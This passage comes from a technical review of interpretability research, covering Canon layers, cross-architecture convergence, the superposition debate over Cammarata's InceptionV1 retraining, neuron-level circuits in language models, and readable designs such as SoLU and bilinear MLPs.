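The vectors $w_0$ to $w_3$ are learned. Models can use these layers before or inside attention and before or inside the MLP. On artificial reasoning tasks, the layers let a transformer carry out two to four times as many steps internally. Simple random averaging also worked well, so much of the benefit seems to come from easy access to neighbouring tokens rather than from the learned weights.

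In a later part of the series, Allen-Zhu tested Canon layers in transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. The largest model needed about 30% fewer training tokens to match the ordinary transformer's best score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These models also used position information in only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the reduction is the combined effect of both changes. Two much larger models, Inkling and Marin 535B-A23B, now apply short convolutions to their keys.

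Related designs use the idea for other purposes. *Optimizing Mixture of Block Attention* (2025) applies a short convolution to keys to help the model select which blocks of text to attend to. *Multi-Token Attention* (2025) mixes the attention scores of neighbouring queries and keys so a head can respond to several words together.

Better scores do not establish that these models form induction heads more easily, though that is a reasonable guess. A smeared key represents the link to the previous token as one visible number per head, so analysts don't need to search for a separate head that makes the link. But a key that mixes four tokens no longer corresponds to a single word, so a table of attention scores for pairs of words is less informative.

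### Convergence in large language models

According to the *universality hypothesis*, networks that learn from similar data develop similar features and circuits even if their architectures differ. If so, their similarities would come mainly from the data. Research on modular addition gives this some support. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) lists seven studies in which the numbers ended up on a circle, and McCracken and colleagues found this in both MLPs and transformers. But Zhong and colleagues trained many networks that did not arrange the numbers this way, so the task does not always lead to this solution.

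Alternatives to transformers for language modelling include *state-space models* such as Mamba2, which compress everything they have read into a memory of fixed size. Linear attention and Gated DeltaNet also use a fixed-size memory but update it by different rules. In the larger study, Allen-Zhu trained Mamba2 and improved versions of linear attention and Gated DeltaNet on identical batches of text. Without Canon layers, Gated DeltaNet did better than linear attention at every size. Adding them to both models brought their average benchmark scores within 0.3 points of each other and made their training losses nearly identical. In the earlier study, removing Mamba2's built-in short convolution reduced its performance to that of plain linear attention. Much of the apparent advantage of the more elaborate update rules may therefore come from mixing neighbouring tokens.

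These models converged in performance, but that doesn't show that they have the same features. The comparison with transformers also shows a lasting effect of architecture. All the models learned from the same text, and the fixed-memory models matched or beat transformers on standard benchmarks. But every fixed-memory model did worse than the transformers of its size at recalling a birth year from a few statements mixed with 500 unrelated tokens. On artificial tasks, the fixed-memory models stored about 40% more facts, while transformers could reason through two to four times as many steps.

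Another result suggests that the training data determine whether a model learns to chain facts together without writing out its reasoning, while the architecture determines how far this skill develops. Allen-Zhu gave models three people's birth years, then three statements such as "Bob was born in the same year as Ann", and asked for Bob's birth year without letting them write out any reasoning. No architecture reliably beat guessing, even with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, against 33% for guessing, but most of this advantage vanished when the prompt included unrelated text. Yet models with fewer than 100 million parameters learned longer chains of reasoning from artificial data designed to teach this skill.

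Comparisons of internal representations are less conclusive. Elie's *J-space, open models* estimates, for each of 4,096 common tokens, the direction in a layer that most raises that token's probability. It compares two models by computing the dot product of every pair of directions within each model, then measuring how similar the two tables of dot products are. Rotating a model's coordinates doesn't affect the result. Different models scored around 0.5 to 0.7 at matching depths, compared with about 0.997 for two estimates from the same model and nearly zero for unrelated random tables.

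The models thus share a lot of structure, but the scores don't show why. Released models usually differ in both data and architecture, and the scores depend on which text researchers use to compute them. An AI agent also ran most of the experiments and wrote most of the article, and Elie claims no expertise in the field.

A direct test would be to train two architectures on the same text and two copies of one architecture on different text, then compare the features within each pair. If data is the main cause of convergence, the two architectures trained on the same text should have more similar features than the two copies trained on different text. Data may not erase every difference, though, because transformers and LSTMs differ in their preference for low-sensitivity functions even before training.

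## Whether tangled neurons are a product of design

Researchers could recover the algorithm for modular addition partly because the task was small. To trace a computation in a larger network, they need components whose functions they can recognize. Neurons are the natural candidates because they form a privileged basis. But the networks that researchers first studied closely had many polysemantic neurons. If superposition explains these neurons, they are almost unavoidable, and redesigning the layers would not untangle a network that has more features than neurons. Several studies disputed this explanation in 2026, and one untangled a well-known network by changing its architecture.

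### Why sharing a neuron can pay

Suppose a network has only one neuron for two features, A and B. Each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other. The neuron's value $x$ is 1 for A and −1 for B, and the two cancel when both are present. Later parts of the network detect A with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and B with $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

| Features present | Share of inputs | Neuron's value | Reading for A | Reading for B |
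|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 4.75% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 4.75% | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 0.25% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The features collide only when both are present, on 5% of 5%, or 0.25%, of inputs. The network then misses both, so sharing the neuron misses 0.005 features per input on average. Reserving the neuron for A would miss B on 5% of inputs, an average of 0.05. For features with probability $p$, the averages are $2p^2$ for sharing and $p$ for reserving, so sharing is better whenever $p$ is below one half, and the ratio between the averages grows as features get rarer.

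Larger groups of neurons can hold many more features in overlapping combinations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes a toy network from Anthropic that had 30 neurons for 400 features. The more combinations a network uses, the greater the risk that two features occurring together will look like a third.

This argument holds whatever A and B mean, so a network that is short of neurons should combine features that rarely occur together, whether or not they are related. Many combinations are about equally good, so the random seed should largely determine which features share a neuron. Knowing one of a neuron's meanings would therefore tell an analyst almost nothing about the others. Smaller networks should also have more tangled neurons than larger ones trained on the same data.

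The formula depends only on how often features occur, and features are pushed to share neurons because the network has too few. Changing how the layers work should therefore make little difference, unless it also changes how many features the network learns or how many neurons it has for them.

### Retraining InceptionV1

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, the network that had done most to popularize the idea. Cammarata works at the interpretability company Goodfire and was one of the researchers behind *Zoom In*. InceptionV1 is the 2014 image classifier with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. When researchers first studied its last layer, they found almost no interpretable neurons.

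Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with architectural improvements that other researchers had since developed, keeping the model's size and training data the same. In the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames the tangled neurons in the original's later layers on design flaws that made those layers "overflow", and says that the weak interpretability tools of the time made them look worse than they were.

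The next experiment varied the size of the improved network, which remained broadly readable across a 300-fold range. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories but did not mix unrelated concepts. A single car neuron responded to many kinds of car, whereas larger versions had separate neurons for particular kinds. This is more direct evidence against superposition than the retraining, because the shortage of neurons should be most severe in a small network.

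The Chinese technology news site 雷峰网 describes a harsher version of the test in its article about the essay, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*. Cammarata cut one early layer from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were still interpretable. One responded to curves and rings in general, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles, and two others responded to circles.

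The early layer may not be the strictest test for superposition, though, because sharing a neuron helps most when features are rare, and curves are common in photographs. A similar cut in a late layer, where neurons respond to things like particular breeds of dog, would put more pressure on the network to combine unrelated features. The experiments across sizes partly address this, since they cover the later layers too.

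### Two famous examples

Cammarata also reinterprets the examples that made researchers believe in superposition. According to 雷峰网, the neuron for cat faces and car fronts detects V shapes. It also responds to the pointed faces of foxes, to flames, and to the V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat, while round faces, balls and wheels push it in the opposite direction. This explains the car fronts and cat faces well, but less obviously the cat legs that Olah and colleagues also found, although a pair of legs can form a V.

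The older method had obscured this. Researchers used to synthesize an image that activated a neuron as strongly as possible, then describe the neuron by what they saw in the image. Because InceptionV1's training data contain many cats and dogs, the synthetic images tended to include whiskers and fur that had little to do with the neuron's function. Cammarata constrained the synthesis to follow the activations that real photographs produce, and examined what suppresses a neuron as well as what excites it.

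The other example is a circuit in which a car feature seems to spread over a set of dog neurons. Olah and colleagues interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata found no later neuron that uses the combination. According to 雷峰网, the supposed dog neurons detect whether an object faces the camera and is symmetrical, which is as useful for recognizing cars as dogs. Cammarata says this was the only circuit of its kind in the original work, and knows of no other published example.

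If both reinterpretations are correct, they remove the best-known evidence for superposition in this network, but they don't show that superposition never happens. Toy networks combine unrelated features when those features are sparse enough, so the dispute is about whether ordinary training creates those conditions in ordinary networks.

### How much of the change came from the architecture

Better tools alone can't explain the result. Cammarata also retrained the original architecture and still got messy deep layers, so the difference between the old and new designs persists when the same person examines both. But 雷峰网 also reports that the new tools made many more neurons readable in the original InceptionV1. It doesn't say how many, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the architecture. If the new tools raised the share of readable neurons in the old last layer from 5%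 to 60%, for example, the architecture would account for less than half of the total improvement.

It also matters which improvements were made. Cammarata's summary describes them as changes meant to help deep layers learn better, and the figure of 99% to 100% is for all of them together. 雷峰网 gives ConvNeXt as an example of a modern architecture. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows much of its design from transformers, and it has residual connections, layer normalization and the GELU activation function, none of which the original InceptionV1 has. Any of these could plausibly relieve an overloaded late layer. For instance, a residual connection lets information bypass a layer that doesn't use it, so that layer's neurons don't have to preserve it.

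The controls Cammarata mentions, size and training data, matter most to the superposition argument, but they could still fall short in two ways. "Size" may refer to the number of parameters, in which case the last layer could have gained neurons even though the model did not grow. Newer image architectures also usually come with newer training recipes, including longer training and stronger regularization. If the recipe changed along with the layers, some of the effect is due to the optimizer.

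The judgement that a neuron is "easily interpretable" is also subjective, and someone who expects to find a V-shape detector may well see V shapes. Such bias could more easily explain a change from 60% to 70% than one from almost none to almost all. A few extra neurons are an unlikely cause, given the 300-fold range of sizes. The experiment is good evidence that InceptionV1's design was a large part of the problem, but it doesn't yet show which component to copy.

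Networks don't seem to have lost accuracy by becoming more readable. 雷峰网 quotes Cammarata as saying that better-performing models are easier to interpret. If so, engineers who care only about performance have been making networks more readable without intending to.

### Recursive generalization

Even in modern networks, many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata explains most of these by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron that responds to one thing starts responding to a related thing, and then to something related to that. One language-model neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and eventually to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

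In an example from 雷峰网, a neuron that recognizes yellow rapeseed flowers in images comes to respond to other yellow things, round things, dogs standing in fields of flowers, and eventually broccoli. An analyst who saw only the rapeseed and the broccoli might conclude that the network had combined them at random.

Superposition and recursive generalization make different predictions about which new meanings a neuron gains during training. Under superposition, a neuron's second meaning can be anything that rarely coincides with the first, while under recursive generalization, each new meaning should resemble something the neuron already responds to at the time. When Cammarata followed the least readable neurons in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, they were taking on meanings similar to the ones they already had.

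This argument depends on watching neurons during training, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost any two concepts. An analyst who saw only a finished neuron that responds to rapeseed and broccoli could invent the steps in between. Cammarata also chose which neurons to follow. A stronger test would be whether people can tell real pairs of meanings from randomly matched ones.

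The explanation also helps less in practice than in theory. It gives researchers a reason to study neurons directly instead of training a sparse autoencoder first, but a neuron that responds to both "diy" and "do it yourself" still needs a longer description than one that responds to a single word. Without copies of the model from earlier in training, an analyst also can't see how the neuron came to respond to both.

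### Neurons in language models

Neurons in language models looked much harder to interpret a few years ago. Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. In the small model it studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could form no hypothesis about it. In the same year, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

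Most current models have a different kind of neuron from the one in the worked example. It multiplies two signals, one of which acts as a gate:

$$n_u=\mathrm{SiLU}\big(w_{\text{gate},u}^{\top}z\big)\cdot\big(w_{\text{up},u}^{\top}z\big),\qquad \mathrm{SiLU}(t)=\frac{t}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $z$ is the normalized residual stream. If the gate's input is 3 and the other signal is −2, the activation is about −5.7. If the gate's input is −3 instead, the activation is only 0.28, because the gate is nearly shut. This kind of neuron can have a strongly positive or strongly negative activation, and Cammarata calls the two directions its *poles*.

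In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Cammarata warns that these numbers depend on which activations are considered weak enough to ignore and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* activates strongly for the ship and weakly for other voyages and steam engines.

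The 90% estimate also depends on counting each neuron's two poles separately. The neuron in the worked example has one job at each pole, so it would count as two clean poles but as one polysemantic neuron. The estimate therefore rules out less superposition than it seems to. This may not matter to an analyst, who can tell the two jobs apart by the sign of the activation.

### Small circuits made of neurons

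In a more controlled study, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons a model needs for a particular task. They used sentence openings such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb must agree with "athlete", not "managers". They ranked every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B by its estimated effect on the choice between a singular and a plural verb. Then they kept the top neurons and replaced the activations of the others with their averages.

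Let $m$ be the score of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. The faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a model $M$ is

$$\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}$$

where $m(\varnothing)$ is the result with every neuron replaced by its average. If the full model scores 4, the empty circuit scores 0 and the circuit scores 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. The same formula also gives a check called completeness, for which one replaces only the circuit's neurons and keeps the rest. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1, and leaves a score of 0 when it is the part removed.

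About 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 MLP neurons were enough to score almost perfectly on both measures. A circuit built from sparse autoencoder features needs about the same number of units. Neurons also have the advantage of being part of the model itself, whereas an autoencoder leaves part of each activation unexplained and can produce plausible features even when the network has learned nothing, as the tests on random networks showed.

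Earlier comparisons had mostly used the coordinates of an MLP's output, which lie in the residual stream. Arora and colleagues used the neuron activations instead, and the circuits became about 100 times smaller. Only the coordinates differ between the two cases, so this result confirms the symmetry argument. The researchers themselves attribute the smaller circuits to the neurons' privileged basis.

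They also changed how they ranked the neurons. The usual method moves each activation in small steps between its values for two contrasting sentences and averages the gradients, which is slow and can be noisy. Their alternative treats the normalization divisors, attention weights and gates from the original run as constants, so it needs only one backward pass. Holding these fixed can misstate how much a component contributes, as it did with direct logit attribution. Here that error affects only the ranking, because the final tests run the original model.

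The neurons in a small circuit don't necessarily have single meanings, and the task makes small circuits easier to find. The sentences in each set follow one template, so replacing a neuron with its average value preserves whatever the sentences have in common. The 200 neurons distinguish singular from plural, but the model may use many more to recognize that a verb comes next.

The method has also worked on a task with more steps. To name the capital of the state that contains a given city, a model has to work out the state first. Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons that represent this step, and could change the model's answer by altering them.

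### Removing the weak activations

Goodfire published its technical evidence in November 2026 in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues. The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 35 billion parameters. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts the router had chosen raised the loss by only 2.9%. If the loss started at 2 nats, it would rise by 0.058 nats, and the model would give the correct token a probability about 5.6% lower on average.

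Most of a neuron's influence comes from its activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. Tigges and colleagues grouped these activations by the earlier neurons that cause them and the later neurons that use them. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. For example, one neuron for Colorado has a rare second role involving tornadoes. They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

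Unlike the older method, this one counts two passages about different subjects as the same role if the neuron has the same function in both. This is reasonable for someone who wants to know how the model computes, but it also means that some of the apparent improvement over 2023 comes from measuring something different.

AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and Tigges and colleagues tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activity. Using the descriptions, another model distinguished passages in which a neuron is active from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because knowing the general subject is often enough. Predicting the activations token by token is harder. When predicted values replaced a neuron's strong activations, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by deleting the neuron. The agents also used the descriptions to write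 texts that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is the most convincing of these, because the description had to hold for text that nobody had seen. But it tests only the role that the description mentions. A text about Colorado can strongly activate the Colorado neuron without showing whether that neuron also responds to tornadoes.

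### What neurons add to the stream

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), part of an Anthropic fellowship programme, focuses on what a neuron writes to the residual stream instead of the texts that activate it. A neuron's output is the simpler of the two because its output vector is fixed.

One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrates the difference. It is active in two otherwise unrelated prompts, one about a password-cracking program and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for John the evangelist. An automatic description of the texts that activate this neuron doesn't mention the name.

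In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Although superposition also predicts that unrelated features rarely coincide, a neuron that served cats and cars with the same sign would add something of both whenever it was active, and other neurons would have to cancel the part that didn't belong. Such cases seem to be rare. A neuron that used opposite signs for its two features, as in the worked example, would be harder to detect, because it would add only one of them at a time.

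They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that these kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Adding outputs together doesn't by itself make later blocks treat a vector the same way, so the model learned this shared meaning. Residual connections probably encourage it, but a study of models that all have residual connections can't measure how much.

Facts depended on many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing a large number of them. Most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. Information spread over many neurons can therefore still be readable, though the analyst has more neurons to read.

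In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also from 2026, the same researchers tested neurons as practical tools. The neurons they selected for detecting harmful text worked better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding neurons' output vectors to the stream steered models about as well as trained methods.

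### A smaller share of a larger number

The figure of 92.2% comes from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9% increase in loss for every model and measured how many neurons each model needed to keep on each token.

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
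|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These models are all dense, meaning they use every MLP neuron on every token. In each family, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed rose about twentyfold.

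Part of this rise comes from depth. The smallest Gemma 3 model has 18 layers and the largest has 62, so the number of neurons needed per layer rises only about sixfold, from roughly 780 to 4,600. The allowance also gets stricter as models improve, because a 2.9% increase in loss is 0.09 nats for a model with a loss of 3.1 but only 0.058 nats for one with a loss of 2.

Even so, fully explaining one prediction would involve far more neurons in the larger model. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 because they were explaining one choice between two verb forms. The two results are compatible, and suggest that neurons are a practical unit for narrow questions but much less so for complete explanations.

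The count doesn't show whether each neuron has one main job, because a large model may draw on more distinct concepts per token, each with its own dedicated neuron. inneratom-ai plans a separate study to test Cammarata's estimate of 90%.

The same study raises a problem with measuring selectivity in mixture-of-experts models. Neurons in these models look unusually selective because their strongest activations fall on few distinct tokens, but each neuron receives only the tokens that the router sends to its expert. A neuron that would respond to both legal and culinary terms will look purely legal if its expert receives only legal texts. In two models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore comes from sorting the tokens.

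This affects the explanation for the neuron's clean behaviour more than whether an analyst can interpret the neuron. If the router never sends culinary texts to an expert, how the expert's neuron would respond to them has no effect on the model. The clean behaviour would then still result from the design, but through the routing rather than anything individual neurons had learned. The study didn't include this check for the model that Tigges and colleagues used, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself.

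That model also has a shared expert that is always active, which Tigges and colleagues left intact. When inneratom-ai included this expert in the count, the share of active neurons kept by their procedure rose from 7.8% to about 18%. Ranking all the active neurons together lowers the share needed for the same loss to 12%.

### Importance and unfamiliar text

Other critics accept some of the essay's observations but doubt that they change much. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes their comments from MIT Technology Review's coverage. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center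 said that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field.

All three responded in October, before any of the November studies appeared. Potts's description fits the language-model part of the essay, which rested on preliminary audits, better than it fits Tigges and colleagues' experiments. Hilton's objection applies even to those experiments, because a list of what every neuron does would not explain how hundreds of thousands of them combine to produce one answer. Cammarata partly agrees, and told MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

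A different objection concerns the texts on which researchers test their explanations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability is valuable mainly because it might predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations. An explanation that works on ordinary web text may tell researchers little that they couldn't learn from reading the prompt. The essay proposes testing explanations on harder material, such as random patterns that the model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, rare tokens that make models behave strangely, system prompts, and attempts to get around a model's safety training.

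This argument comes without an experiment, but Shone and Dunlap support its premise by citing earlier work by Bolukbasi and colleagues, in which the explanation of a neuron changed with the data set. A neuron that seems to respond to one thing in news articles may respond to another in computer code. The objection is especially strong for safety, because the inputs that matter most there often haven't been collected yet.

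### What finished models can't settle

The reported share of interpretable neurons in language models rose from 1.7% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026, but this increase shouldn't be credited to architecture. The models also differ in size and training data, and the later audit uses better tools, counts each pole separately, and allows for related offshoots. Cammarata reports roughly similar results for dense and mixture-of-experts models, which suggests that readable neurons don't require routing, but nobody trained those models to be comparable.

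There is a theoretical reason to think that the transformer's proportions matter. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models near their full capacity to use superposition in the residual stream but not among the neurons. The stream needs compression much more, because every layer shares it and an MLP block usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Superposition in both places would cause too much interference, and Linsefors doubts that correcting the errors would be worthwhile. Linsefors also cites evidence from a method for splitting a model's weights into separate mechanisms, which finds fewer active mechanisms in the MLPs than there are neurons.

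This would explain how Turner and colleagues could find a great deal of interference between components that communicate through the residual stream, even though the 2026 studies found neurons that are mostly readable. If Linsefors is right, making the MLPs much narrower should tangle their neurons, and widening the stream should reduce interference without much effect on the neurons. None of the language-model studies trained models to test these predictions.

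InceptionV1 is therefore the only one of these cases in which someone changed a design and its neurons became readable. Language models may not gain much more from the same changes. If residual connections and normalization made the difference in InceptionV1, transformers have had both since 2017, which could partly explain why their neurons are as readable as they are. Going further would require engineers to make changes for the sake of interpretability, and those changes may not improve performance enough to justify the effort.

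## Architectures designed to be read

Several research groups have redesigned the transformer to make it easier to read, and most accepted some loss of performance. Their designs constrain the activation function, the residual stream, or the units in which a network stores meaning. Some designs guarantee a readable form whatever the weights are, just as every transformer guarantees additive composition. Others only make a readable solution more likely, so someone still has to inspect each trained network to see whether the design worked.

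### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the GELU activation function with one they called SoLU:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)=x\odot\mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

Here $x$ holds the inputs to all the neurons in a layer. GELU acts on each neuron separately, but with the softmax, a strong input to one neuron suppresses the others. This mostly weakens features that are spread over several neurons. The table compares two features of equal strength in a layer of eight neurons.

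| | Feature on one neuron | Feature spread over four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 4 on one neuron, 0 on seven | 2 on four neurons, 0 on four |
| After SoLU | 3.5 on one neuron, 0 on seven | 0.44 on four neurons, 0 on four |
| Length of the vector after SoLU | 3.5 | 0.88 |
| After SoLU and layer normalization | 2.6 on one neuron, −0.4 on seven | 1 on four neurons, −1 on four |
| Length after normalization | 2.8 | 2.8 |

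Training should therefore favour solutions that put each important feature on its own neuron. To find out whether it did, some of the researchers looked at 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary one at each of five sizes, without knowing which was which. For each neuron, they read about 20 passages that strongly activated it and had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion parameters, the figures were 42% and 33%.

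SoLU alone hurt performance about as much as making the model 30% to 50% smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding layer normalization after the activation function. With it, SoLU models performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

Unfortunately, normalization also brings back what SoLU suppressed. As the table shows, it gives both features the same length again. Since normalization removes a vector's overall size (ignoring $\varepsilon$), the softmax's denominator cancels:

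$$\mathrm{LN}\big(x\odot\mathrm{softmax}(x)\big)=\mathrm{LN}\big(x\odot e^{x}\big)$$

The denominator doesn't affect the model's output. It changes only the activations before normalization, which are the ones the researchers examined. So a feature spread over many neurons can look negligible to an analyst but still have a large effect on later layers.

The remaining exponential still affects the output because it enlarges the biggest inputs most. If a ninth neuron receives an input of 4 while the spread feature is present, each of the spread feature's values falls from half of that neuron's value to about one fifteenth of it, and normalization doesn't restore the original ratio. Elhage and colleagues suggest that in SoLU networks, features with their own neurons dominate when present, and features spread across neurons matter mainly when the others are absent.

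To check this, one of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After normalization, many more of the weak activations were unrelated to those words, as the two-tier account predicts. This is only informal evidence, because the researcher knew which examples were which. A stronger test would delete the weak activations after normalization and measure how much the loss rises.

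Competition between neurons explains only part of the rise from 35% to 60%, because a 16-layer model with the extra normalization but no SoLU scored about halfway between the other two models. Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about the test, because a neuron's strongest activations can share a theme while its weaker ones do not. SoLU also seems less necessary now than in 2022, since Arora and colleagues found that circuits made of ordinary neurons are as small as those made of sparse autoencoder features.

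### MLPs made only of products

*Bilinear MLPs* make a stronger promise. A bilinear neuron is the gated neuron of current models without the function SiLU, so it simply multiplies two signals:

$$n_u=\big(w_u^{\top}z\big)\big(v_u^{\top}z\big)$$

The layer's output in any direction is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, collect these weights in a symmetric matrix $Q$, with one entry for each pair, and split it into perpendicular directions $q_i$ (its eigenvectors):

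$$z^{\top}Qz=\sum_i\lambda_i\,\big(q_i^{\top}z\big)^2$$

Each number $\lambda_i$ measures how much the squared component of the input along direction $q_i$ raises or lowers the output. The formula is exact for every input, and an analyst can derive it from the weights alone, whereas layers that use ReLU or SiLU have no comparable formula.

Negation makes a good small example. Let $n$ be 1 if the text has just said "not" and 0 otherwise, and let $s$ be 1 for a positive word, −1 for a negative word and 0 for neither. One bilinear neuron can compute $-ns$ and use it to raise the scores of positive words. Its two directions give

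$$-ns=\tfrac14(n-s)^2-\tfrac14(n+s)^2$$

| Present | $n$ | $s$ | First term | Second term | Effect on positive words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| "bad" | 0 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0 |
| "not" and "bad" | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "not" and "good" | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Either signal alone activates both directions equally, so the two cancel. When both signals are present, they activate only one direction, so the neuron predicts positive words after "not bad" and negative words after "not good".

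Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. For a feature that makes positive words more likely after a negation, the matrix had one large positive eigenvalue (0.62) and one large negative one (−0.66). The two corresponding directions alone gave a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation, or 0.76 counting only the cases in which it was active. The researchers say they cherry-picked this circuit, but across three models with up to 335 million parameters, two directions gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

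Their best evidence comes from an image puzzle with a known answer. A network learned to classify pictures by whether they resembled a certain handwritten 1 or its photographic negative, and a single eigenvector, read from the weights, contained the rule. Researchers had previously solved the puzzle for a conventional network, but they needed several methods, the training data and a hint. In digit classifiers, the most important directions were also similar across random seeds, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so an analyst wouldn't have to start over with each network.

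Deep language models are harder to interpret this way because the formula requires knowing which output directions are meaningful. In the language models, those directions came from sparse autoencoders, and the results depended heavily on how the autoencoders were trained. When Pearce and colleagues trained one 16 times longer, its reconstruction error barely changed, but the average correlation with the two-direction approximation rose from 0.17 to 0.59. The weights between features are exact, but the features are still estimates, and an eigenvector may have more than one meaning.

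Bilinear transformers perform almost as well as those with the usual gated neurons. With the same amount of data, a small bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a gated one. The gated model needed 6% fewer passes through the data to match the bilinear one, but with equal training time the gap almost disappeared. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing the activation function from its gates. After 400 million tokens of further training, its loss was about 0.05 higher than an unconverted control's, and the gap was still shrinking.

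*Tensor-transformer variants are surprisingly performant* extends the idea to attention by replacing the softmax with the product of two tables of attention scores. Models with about 500 million parameters needed roughly 4% more batches of data than an ordinary transformer to reach the same loss. Smaller versions did much worse. The post's estimate for bilinear attention ranges from 15% worse to 10% better.

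A bigger problem is that the formulas grow when layers are combined. One bilinear MLP multiplies inputs in pairs, a second multiplies those products together, and after six layers the output contains products of up to 64 inputs. An exact formula for the whole network exists, but nobody could read it term by term. Researchers can still use it in other ways. For instance, *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) proposes a measure of similarity between networks based on this kind of formula.

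*Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that an ordinary transformer can also be written as a single table, but the table is different for every input. For a text of 1,000 tokens and a residual stream of 512 dimensions, it would have about 260 billion entries. A bilinear layer has the advantage that one description covers all inputs.

### Separate streams for attention and MLPs

Nothing in an ordinary residual stream records whether attention or an MLP wrote a given part of it. Kerce and Fox (2026), in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*, split the stream into two:

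$$
\begin{aligned}
x&=x_t+x_e\\
x_t&\to x_t+\mathrm{Attention}(x,\,x_t)\\
x_e&\to x_e+\mathrm{MLP}(x)
\end{aligned}
$$

The token stream $x_t$ starts as the word embeddings, and only attention adds to it. The context stream $x_e$ starts at zero, and only the MLPs add to it. Attention heads compute their attention weights from both streams but copy only from the token stream.

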